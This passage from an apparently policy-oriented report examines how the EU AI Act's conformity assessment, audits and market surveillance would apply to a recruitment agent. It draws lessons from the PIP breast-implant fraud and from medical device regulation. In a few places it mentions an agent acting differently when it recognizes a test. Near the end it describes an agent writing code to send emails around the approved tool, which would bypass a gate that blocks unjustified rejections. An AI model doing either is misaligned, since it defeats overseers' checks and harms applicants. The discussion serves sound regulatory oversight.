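A notified body has much stronger powers. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, a page of its AI Act help site, sets out the procedure. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. The amended Article 43(3) carries most of its powers over to products in Section A of Annex I:

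| Power | When the notified body uses it | For Section A products |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the quality management system (point 3) | Always | Yes, since July 2026 |
| See the training, validation and testing data (4.3) | Where relevant and necessary | Yes |
| Demand further evidence or tests from the provider (4.4) | At its discretion | Yes |
| Run tests itself (4.4) | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it | Yes |
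| Get access to the model and its parameters (4.5) | As a last resort, on a reasoned request | Yes |
| Require retraining before a new application (4.6) | When the training data break the rules | Yes |
| Audit the provider periodically (5) | Always, with tests of the system if it wishes | Yes, since July 2026 |

The parts of Annex VII on applications, certificates and later changes to a certified system don't apply here, so the product's own law governs those matters.

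Point 4.4 is the most important for evidence about an agent's behavior. If recruitment agents went to notified bodies, an examiner who doubted the limit of 0.4% wrongful rejections could demand another 1,000 runs, or write new scenarios and run them. An examiner who was still not satisfied would have to test the agent directly. But one who found the provider's reports convincing could approve the agent without ever running it. Tests are also optional during the periodic audits, whose stated purpose is to make sure that the provider keeps to its approved quality management system.

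The power to inspect the model may be less useful than it seems. The recruitment agent's provider doesn't have the model's parameters, and Annex VII doesn't oblige the company that built the model to hand them over. An examiner can learn most of what the agent does by running it. Parameters could help explain the agent's behavior, for instance whether it acts differently when it recognizes a test, but probably few examiners could do that analysis.

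An Annex VII assessment still covers more than procedures. Jacobs and colleagues report that both the European association of accreditation bodies and CEN-CENELEC prefer the product certification standard for these examiners, because they also assess technical documentation. For some product procedures, the association instead recommends the standard for management system auditors, with the added requirement that the auditors know the product.

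Until July 2026, examiners of Annex I products had the powers over data, tests and models but no general duty under the AI Act to assess or audit quality management. Jacobs and colleagues found that several product procedures involve no such audits. In one common procedure, the examiner approves a specimen of the product and the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. The omnibus added that duty, which the European Parliament and Council describe as a technical correction. The change mostly adds process evidence, though examiners may now also retest a certified product during an audit.

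### The AI Office's role before sale

The omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, responsible for some tests and assessments before sale. Article 75(1e) limits this role to high-risk systems that the office supervises and that need a third-party assessment.

The AI Office supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, except Annex I products, which the omnibus leaves to national authorities. It also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Its role in testing systems before sale seems to cover little besides biometrics, since the other uses in Annex III go through internal control. If the company behind the recruitment agent's model launched its own recruitment agent, the office would supervise that agent but wouldn't test it before sale.

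The new role doesn't add examiners either, because the Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies. A provider normally applies to a notified body of its choice, but under Article 75(1e) it applies to the Commission, which gives the work to a notified body. The provider pays the body, but the body acts for the Commission, which can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

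### What authorities can inspect after sale

The recruitment agent's first official outside examiner may be a market surveillance authority. Under Article 74, the authority can get full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where its work requires this. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found those checks insufficient.

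General EU law on market surveillance also lets authorities inspect without notice, acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. An authority could therefore subscribe to the recruitment agent in the name of an invented employer and run 1,000 applications through it. This would protect better against a Volkswagen-style deception than any announced test, because the provider can't prepare a special version for a customer it doesn't recognize as the authority. The model might still detect that the applications were artificial.

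Under Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the market surveillance authority to organize technical testing of a system. They can do this if the documentation doesn't show whether a company has broken the laws they enforce. A rejected applicant's discrimination complaint could therefore lead to an examination of what the agent does.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can also order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and it can appoint outside experts. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection or investigation risks daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

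All this leaves the authorities free to choose what to test. If an authority had 2,000 recruitment systems on its list and tested 20 a year, testing them all would take a century. Complaints and incident reports would help it choose, but applicants rarely know that software made a mistake about them.

EU member states had until August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the EU AI Act. Another 12 had pending proposals, had made announcements or had appointed one of the two, and six had named neither.

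### How many notified bodies exist

The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO. Company announcements and the state of national preparations suggest that very few bodies, possibly none, are listed there under the AI Act.

DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the act. BSI, the British standards and certification company, obtained a temporary accreditation on 24 March. Both accreditations came from the Dutch accreditation council and cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorization. Neither covers recruitment or products, which is easy to miss in the announcements.

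Accreditation is a finding that a company is competent to do the work. Designation comes afterwards. The member state must then officially notify the Commission and the other states, according to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Only bodies that have completed this process may carry out third-party assessments under the act. DEKRA says it is authorized to assess the three kinds of system, but it would need to be a notified body to issue the act's certificates.

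In the final step of designation, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. The national assessment before that is slower and can't start in a country with no notifying authority. In medical device regulation, designation has often taken well over a year.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in 2025 that a shortage of examiners could "massively hinder" regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from easier designation, so they have an interest in giving this warning. When legislators reached a deal on the omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB expected designation procedures to begin only after further EU and national rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies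 and then examine the products before August 2028. Makers of biometric systems would have even less time, because the rules for them apply in December 2027.

### What the omnibus does about the shortage

The European Parliament and Council tried to speed up designation for bodies that already examine products. If the product law provides for it, a body can submit a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act, and go through one joint assessment. A body that works under several product laws applies only once for the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

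Bodies already designated under the laws in Section A of Annex I also have interim powers to assess AI in the products those laws cover, but only if an authority checked during their product designation that they meet four requirements of the AI Act. They must be independent of the provider, avoid conflicting work such as consultancy, be professionally competent, and have enough staff with relevant expertise, including knowledge of the relevant types of AI. A body that has inspected lifts for 20 years may be independent even though no authority has ever checked its knowledge of AI. A strict reading of the condition would exclude that body. A lenient reading would make more examiners available, but there would be less reason to trust them.

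Bodies with interim powers must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether a body that applies on the last day keeps its interim powers afterwards. In a recital, the Parliament and Council describe the powers as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end them in January 2028, six months before the rules for products apply. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the powers. A recital can't override an article, so a body that applied in time can probably continue, but manufacturers will want the Commission to confirm this before they pay for an examination.

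These measures don't help with biometric systems that aren't part of a regulated product, although the rules for those systems apply eight months earlier.

### What a designation for agentic AI would mean

A notified body's designation under the AI Act covers only certain kinds of system. Authorities specify these with codes from Annex XIV, which the omnibus added. Eleven codes stand for product laws and three for kinds of biometric system. Eight more describe technologies, such as systems that process text or images. A notified body needs the codes for both the system's use and its technology. For an AI system in a medical device, for example, the product code would be AIP 0111.

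Agentic AI is listed under the last technology code, AIH 0401, which is for "other emerging AI technologies" that the other codes don't cover. But an agent that runs on a language model, as most now do, also fits AIH 0301, which covers generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models. The mention of agentic AI in AIH 0401 suggests that legislators wanted agents there despite this overlap. A cautious body would apply for both codes.

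AIH 0401 is weak evidence of competence. Annex XIV doesn't describe what an examiner must know or be able to do to receive a code. A body with experience of some other emerging technology could apply for the same code as one that has spent years building test calendars and email servers for agents, and a provider couldn't tell them apart by the code alone. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the competences of these bodies and how to designate them, according to a list on IPEX, an exchange for EU parliamentary documents. It can also amend the codes, so it could give agents one of their own.

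Until then, national authorities could borrow a method from laboratories, which routinely analyze samples whose contents someone else already knows. An authority would give each applicant a practice agent with ten planted faults. The agent might delete an appointment when the calendar is full, or report sending an email that it never sent. An applicant that reviewed only documents would find almost none of the faults.

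No code exists for recruitment or for any other Annex III use outside biometrics, so the recruitment agent's provider couldn't find a designated examiner even if it wanted one.

### The case for more outside examination

When the recruitment agent's provider assesses itself, it chooses the pass mark, designs the test, runs it and judges the result. The people most affected are applicants, who have no say in which agent an employer buys. Outsiders also find things that a developer misses. UK AISI did so with Mythos 5, even though its developer, Anthropic, has more testing expertise than nearly any company that sells recruitment software.

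In a recital to the original act, legislators agreed that outside examination was important but limited it "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety. That was a fair reason in 2024, and the few accreditations since then suggest that it still is. A lift inspector who received the recruitment agent's file would probably examine the quality management system, because that part resembles familiar work. This would add more process evidence and a certificate that employers might take as proof that the agent works.

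Cost is the usual objection to examining agents. If two specialists took four weeks at €1,500 a day each, an examination would cost €60,000. A provider with 50 customers paying €20,000 a year would spend 6% of its annual revenue, but one with three customers would spend all of it. Finding specialists may be harder than finding the money. Examining 1,000 systems in a year would take about 200 specialists working full time, and AI developers want to hire the same people.

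As Jacobs and colleagues note, critics also point out that notified bodies are private organizations under contract with the companies they examine. The act forbids them to advise those companies and requires them to tell each other about certificates they refuse, so a provider can't quietly take a rejected agent elsewhere. But an examiner known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one.

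There is good evidence that results can be corrupted when companies choose and pay their own examiners. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less. AI assessments in Europe differ greatly from pollution audits in Gujarat, but the incentive is the same. Article 75(1e) partly addresses the problem by giving the Commission control over the work, though the provider still pays the examiner.

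Meanwhile, voluntary testing is growing. In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes that include the performance of language models (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A provider could buy such a test to support its file, but the providers with the worst agents have the least reason to do so.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend all or part of the outside examination in Annex VII to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment through internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For recruitment agents, it could require notified bodies to test the agent but let providers assess their own quality management systems.

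In a small test of this kind, the examiner could run the agent on 300 applications that the provider has never seen and have a panel check the roughly 270 rejections, which would take 45 hours at ten minutes each. If the panel finds four or more wrongful rejections, the agent goes to a full examination. This would happen about 3% of the time for an agent exactly at the 0.4% limit, and about 98% of the time for one with a true wrongful-rejection rate of 3%. Three hundred runs can't confirm that an agent meets its limit, but they would expose most providers whose reported figures are badly wrong.

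## What medical device regulation shows about audits and product tests

Notified bodies have examined medical devices in the European Union since the 1990s, under laws with the same basic structure as the AI Act. In that time, 13 audits failed to reveal one fraud, and the industry is still adapting to a reform that legislators adopted nearly ten years ago.

### How PIP passed its audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world. It hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, which approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for devices, PIP also had to submit the implant's design. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, states in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received its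 certificate 19 days later, on 15 March.

The approved design specified a gel from the American supplier Nusil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling many of its implants with an industrial silicone. In 2004 it bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP 13 times by its own count, on average once every eleven and a half months. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV* reports that the auditors never found a breach of the rules. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), however, they noted serious and recurring deviations in sterilization and complaint handling, then played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certification.

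When PIP's employees learned that an audit was coming, they hid the industrial gel and removed its purchase from the computer records, but they left the entries for the approved Nusil gel unchanged. The auditors examined the purchasing department several times between November 2004 and February 2009, so they could have seen that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the implants it made. TÜV Rheinland later argued that its job was only to check, by sampling, that PIP ordered, received and stored its materials as the quality system prescribed.

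So documents could have exposed the fraud. The auditors used them to check that PIP had a purchasing procedure, but they could also have used them to find out what was in the implants.

The French medicines agency discovered the substitution during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and its managers were convicted of fraud in 2016. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the industrial gel was inflammatory and the implants might rupture early. Of the about 30,000 women in France who had PIP implants, more than 18,000 had them removed. An earlier article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV*, cites the agency's count of over 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 adverse effects, and an estimate of 300,000 women affected worldwide.

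Reports from patients and surgeons revealed the problem slowly. TÜV Rheinland told the courts that the reported rupture rate of PIP implants stayed at about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, similar to other makers' rates, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, monitoring after release took seven years to reveal a fault that a laboratory could have found by analyzing the gel from a few implants.

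### What the courts required of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the device directive then in force required.

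In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect without notice or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies are involved to protect the devices' end users, but it left the conditions for liability to national law.

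This rule has a gap, because an examiner who never looks at the product is unlikely to find evidence that something is wrong with it. Much then depends on what counts as evidence, and national courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the EU ruling, reports that every German court to decide a PIP case had cleared the company, while a French court had found it liable. The German federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

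The French litigation lasted much longer. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the Cour de cassation revived the case in 2018. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to find the company liable. In its view, the mismatch between gel and implants was obvious and called for further investigation, in particular unannounced checks, which would have exposed the hidden gel.

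TÜV Rheinland reasonably objected that comparing PIP's purchases with its production meant sorting orders by product and allowing for stock, because PIP bought seven other silicone gels from Nusil and made several kinds of implant. It argued that nobody would do this without already suspecting the gel. But auditors could have noticed without any sorting that purchases had fallen to zero for a year. The Cour de cassation also pointed out that they could have asked the supplier how much it had delivered.

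In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in both cases and objected mainly to the start dates. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had compensated one distributor only from September 2006, although the purchases of 2004 already justified a visit. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings, from 2024, holding that a certifier can be liable for failing to make such inspections.

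The judges also criticized the examiner for growing too close to its client. TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary supplied the auditors, managed the commercial relationship with PIP and set the notified body's fee.

### The 2017 Medical Device Regulation

The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory. Several of its rules on audits read like a list of what went wrong at PIP:

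| At PIP | Under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Employees knew when auditors were coming and hid the gel | The notified body visits without notice at least once every five years |
| TÜV Rheinland took no implant from the production line to analyze it, as the Toulon court found | The auditors test a sample of devices during the unannounced visit, or take samples from the market |
| Nobody compared the gel with the number of implants | For class III devices, the auditors test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities match the finished devices |
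| The same firm's auditors and their client grew close | A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row |

The AI Act's periodic audits, by comparison, leave tests to the notified body's discretion.

The regulation also requires stronger clinical evidence. For implants and class III devices, the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation, a study of the device in patients. Under the old directives, many manufacturers cited studies of a similar device instead. They can still do this in some cases, but if a competitor makes that device, they need a contract that gives them full access to its technical documentation. For the riskiest implants, an independent expert panel reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. Manufacturers of all these devices have to keep collecting clinical data after release.

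A provider of an AI agent might also try to avoid testing by arguing that its agent closely resembles one that somebody else has tested. A sensible response, based on the device rules, would be to let the provider rely on the other agent's results if it has access to that agent's technical file and can show that the two agents are alike.

### Whether the stricter rules worked

The French judgments are good evidence that the new checks would have caught PIP. Its employees took precautions only when they expected auditors. The fraud also lasted more than seven years, so even with one surprise visit every five years, auditors would have come while it was going on.

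It is much harder to establish that the rules have made devices safer in general. No published comparison seems to show that devices certified under the regulation fail less often than older ones. Prescrire, a French medical journal independent of the industry, expected the notified bodies' stronger powers to take several years to have any effect. Many older devices are still on sale under their old certificates, so there is little to compare so far.

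Official figures do show how notified bodies certify devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey funded by the Commission, covers all 52 bodies designated under the regulation. By the end of February 2026 they had issued 18,010 certificates:

| What the notified body examined | Certificates | Share |
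|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's quality system | 11,694 | 64.9% |
| The technical documentation of a product | 6,298 | 35.0% |
| A specimen of the product (type examination) | 4 | 0.02% |
| The finished products themselves (product verification) | 14 | 0.08% |

Only about one certificate in a thousand, 18 in all, comes from a procedure built around testing the device. Examiners may also have tested other devices, since they can order tests when a file leaves them in doubt and must test samples on their unannounced visits. But even after a reform that followed a fraud over a product's contents, a "product certificate" nearly always means that someone has assessed a file.

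Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by then, or about 3%, most often because the device lay outside their designation or the application was incomplete. The survey lists unmet requirements and unresolved defects only among the "other" reasons. A low refusal rate doesn't prove leniency, since a manufacturer can repair a weak device during the assessment or withdraw it. But the refusals show very little about how often examiners found that a device didn't work.

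### What stricter examination cost

The new rules applied from May 2021, and applications quickly outran certificates:

| | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between the two columns is not the number of applications still waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates, nearly 10,000 of the applications concern changes to existing certificates, and some notified bodies have changed how they count. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers about four fifths of the market, shows the same rise, from 180 certificates in 2020 to 13,953 in 2025.

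Among the notified bodies that had certified a quality system and a product together, 51% reported that it took 13 to 18 months and 41% that it took longer. The bodies count from the signing of the contract, which in about a third of cases comes more than two months after the application.

By the end of 2025, a shortage of examiners was only part of the reason for long waits. An earlier round of the survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients, and the same number reported that manufacturers were asking to submit their files later than planned. In the February 2026 round, only 14 of the 52 said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. About 90% of the manufacturers are small or medium-sized companies, which may never have had to compile so much evidence before.

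Some companies dropped products instead. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range to cope with the complexity of the rules. It would be useful to know how many of these products were good devices with a small market, whose withdrawal would be a loss to patients, and how many could never have met the requirements, in which case the regulation would have succeeded.

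### Comparing the two postponements

The Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from May 2020. Legislators postponed this to May 2021 because of the Covid pandemic, and in 2023 they gave devices with older certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk. By the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with older certificates had finished moving their devices to the new rules, and none said that all had. Some devices could remain on sale under old certificates more than 11 years after legislators adopted the regulation.

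The AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed only once so far, but experience in the medical device sector may be a reason to doubt that the new dates will hold.

But the two delays have very different effects because the AI Act has no predecessor. A device maker that waited still had a certificate under the old directives and a notified body supervising it. Until December 2027, an employer can use the recruitment agent without an assessment under the act, and applicants have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

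The 2023 extension for devices also came with conditions. A manufacturer qualified only if it had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract by September 2024. The Digital Omnibus sets no such conditions for AI providers, so they can let the extra 16 months pass without preparing. Requiring them to register a test plan by a certain date, for example, would have added little burden and given authorities some idea of who was working on compliance.

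The reasons for haste also differ. In 2023, legislators feared that hospitals would run out of devices, a shortage that could have killed people. If employers had to wait a year for a recruitment agent, recruiters would continue to read the applications themselves.

### Published evidence for medical AI

Software that reads medical images resembles the recruitment agent more than an implant does, because its errors depend on its input. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products on sale in Europe. They found none for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, about half of them independent of the product's vendor.

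Most of the papers measured diagnostic accuracy, meaning how often the software was right about an image. Van Leeuwen and colleagues ranked the evidence on a scale whose higher levels cover whether the software changes doctors' decisions, whether patients do better, and whether the benefit justifies the cost. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence at these levels.

A follow-up study co-authored by van Leeuwen (Antonissen and colleagues, 2025) covered 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. The share of products with any peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18% to 31%. This is a clear improvement, but about a third of the products still had no peer-reviewed evidence. The share of independent papers fell slightly, from 49% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

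Even when no study of a product has been published, the manufacturer's file may contain studies that outsiders never see. Prescrire reports that patients and court experts want judges to favor disclosure of such data. Many products in the first review also had certificates under the old directives, which let companies assess much of their own software. But an unpublished study is of little use to a hospital choosing a product, and an employer choosing a recruitment agent will have the same difficulty.

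The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and this route often requires no new clinical study. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorized devices, or 43%. Only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomized trial. Windecker and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% and stated that there was none for 24%. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women.

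In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Early recalls suggest that testing could have found some faults before release, although a recall can also mean that a company is monitoring its product carefully.

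A model that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals shows why it matters who runs a test and where. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals could use it without FDA clearance. Epic reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63%, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Similarly, the recruitment agent could easily perform worse than it did in its provider's test if an employer's applicants differ from those in the test.

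The scale that van Leeuwen and colleagues used would also suit recruitment. A test of wrongful rejections measures the agent's accuracy, but not whether recruiters choose better with its help or whether the employer ends up with better staff and treats applicants more fairly. The AI Act requires no evidence on either question, whereas the maker of a class III device has to show that the device's clinical benefits outweigh its risks.

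### How the device rules and the AI Act apply together

The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, two committees of national authorities, published joint guidance in June 2025 on AI devices that fall under both EU medical device law and the AI Act. A program that marks possible fractures on X-rays usually counts as high-risk under the AI Act, because software that informs a diagnosis normally belongs to class IIa or higher and a notified body must assess it. A class I device that its maker may assess alone does not count as high-risk.

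The manufacturer can keep one technical file and one quality system for both the device rules and the AI Act, and a notified body examines both sets of requirements in the same procedure. The device rules require clinical evidence. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, automatic logging and human oversight that the device rules treat only in general terms or not at all. For an agent that acts on patients' behalf, say by ordering follow-up scans, the combination would be stronger than either law alone, because a clinical study would show what happens to patients and the log would show the agent's steps leading to those outcomes.

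Device makers mostly see the AI Act's requirements as duplicating the device rules. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wanted legislators to apply the AI requirements through the device rules alone. The European Parliament backed the idea for a while. Its amendments of March 2026, described in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, would have moved all the laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, including the device rules, to Section B. The act barely applies directly to products covered by Section B. The Commission is supposed to write corresponding requirements into the laws on those products later.

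The final deal in May moved machinery but not medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* calls the question "now settled". As a concession to device makers, the European Parliament and Council agreed that the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own law already gives equivalent protection. That seems a better answer to duplication than moving the whole sector, because someone first has to identify which requirements are duplicated.

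It may also be too early to call the matter settled. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules, which is still going through the legislature. Osborne Clarke explains that the proposal contains the same move to Section B. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would also lower the risk class of certain devices, end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

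Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reports that the member states' health ministers have agreed on a common position on the revision. The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) expected the full Parliament to vote in December 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate a final text. If that text keeps the move to Section B, AI devices could leave the AI Act's main regime before the rules for them apply in August 2028.

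TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the member states' version would reduce independent checks and create safety gaps. The association represents German testing companies, which earn money from those checks. It still has a point about timing, because legislators are loosening the device rules before anyone has measured what the stricter ones achieved.

### What carries over to an agent

Product testing would be harder for an agent than for PIP's implants. An implant's gel is the same whoever receives it, so a laboratory needs to test only a few samples. If half of PIP's implants contained industrial silicone, a random sample of five would have included at least one implant with it 97% of the time.

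An agent that wrongly rejects 0.4% of applicants does so only for certain applications, so five random runs would have about a 2% chance of revealing a wrongful rejection. An examiner would need around 865 runs to raise that chance to 97%. An examiner who copied the device rules literally, with a surprise visit and a handful of samples, would therefore learn very little about an agent.

Software makes up for this in other ways. A laboratory destroys the implants it cuts open, and a clinical investigation can take years and put patients at risk. An examiner can run an agent 865 times in about a day on invented or past applications without harming anyone. If a run costs 50 cents, the whole test costs about €430, excluding the cost of having people judge the results. Each copy of a given version is also identical, whereas PIP could fill one batch with approved gel and the next with something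 else. The device sector has good reasons to rely on files and small samples, because its tests are slow and expensive, but most of those reasons don't apply to a recruitment agent.

But substitution is also a risk for agents. A provider could test its agent on an expensive model and then quietly run it on a cheaper one for customers. The technical file would stay the same, and customers might not notice for months.

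The check that TÜV Rheinland failed to make would work for AI agents with little change. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. If the agent uses 20,000 tokens on each application, 50,000 applications a year come to a billion tokens. An invoice for 300 million tokens would mean that something else handled most of the applications. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a smaller model that handles the simple cases, but then the file should mention that model and the provider should have tested it. An auditor who asked for the invoice and the number of applications could find out in about five minutes what to ask next.

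## Keeping the assessment valid as the agent changes

Secretly swapping the tested model for a cheaper one would be fraud, but most changes to an agent are honest. The recruitment agent's provider will add tools, fix faults and adopt new versions of its supplier's model. The agent may also collect notes on how each hiring manager likes to work. After any of these changes, the test results in the file may no longer describe the agent accurately.

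### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, in which the legislators explain the rule, includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Taken literally, that would cover a great many updates.

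Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This partly repeats the definition of substantial modification, which already excludes changes the provider planned, but it makes clear that the plan must cover the system's performance as well as the change itself.

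The concept comes from older product law. Nannini and colleagues set out the three-part test for software in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to that law. An update creates a new product if it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, if the hazard is different or the risk is higher, and if someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

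The AI Act is stricter in two ways. Its definition of a substantial modification doesn't require an increase in risk, so an update that makes the agent more accurate could count. And under Article 43(4), a new assessment is due even if the modified system stays with the employer that already uses it, so a provider can't avoid one by arguing that it hasn't released anything new.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that under the Blue Guide a manufacturer needn't repeat tests in a new assessment on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The recruitment agent's provider carries out the new assessment itself, by internal control. It also decides whether the change was substantial, and nobody will correct a wrong decision unless an authority investigates.

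### Four changes to the recruitment agent

| Change | New assessment if the provider didn't plan it? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for searching the web | Yes | How minor a tool must be to make no difference |
| Memory that builds up in use | Probably, once it shifts the results | Whether stored notes are a change to the system at all |
| Retraining on data from use | Probably, if the results shift | Whether retraining by engineers counts as continuing to learn |
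| A new model from the supplier | Almost certainly | Whether a provider can plan for a model it has never seen |

With a web search tool, the agent can read applicants' social media pages, a hazard missing from the first risk assessment. It would also rank people on information outside their applications, so the old test results no longer cover its behavior. A tool that only looks up public holidays creates no significant new hazard and probably needs no new assessment.

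In a similar example from CERRE, a retailer adds video analysis to its recruitment system and also uses it to judge staff for promotion. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. An employer that connects the recruitment agent to a new tool may not realize that it could be taking on those duties.

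Changes caused by memory are harder to classify because no engineer makes them. The agent might record that one manager turned down three applicants with career gaps, and from then on rank such applicants lower for that manager, even though its software and model have not changed. Nannini and colleagues accept learning within a single session as normal behavior if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They consider memory that persists across sessions and gradually changes the agent's behavior one of the hardest cases.

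A provider can account for memory in its plan by limiting what the agent may store, deleting notes after a set period, such as 90 days, and running part of the test with a full memory. It can hardly claim to have foreseen the effects of a full memory if it never tested the agent with one.

Agents that can write code complicate this further. Kaptein and colleagues describe how such an agent could write itself a function that sends emails without going through the approved email tool. If the recruitment agent did this, it would bypass the gate that blocks rejections without a recorded reason. Most agents that companies now use can't run code so freely, but if one can, a note it saves may amount to a new tool that nobody has assessed.

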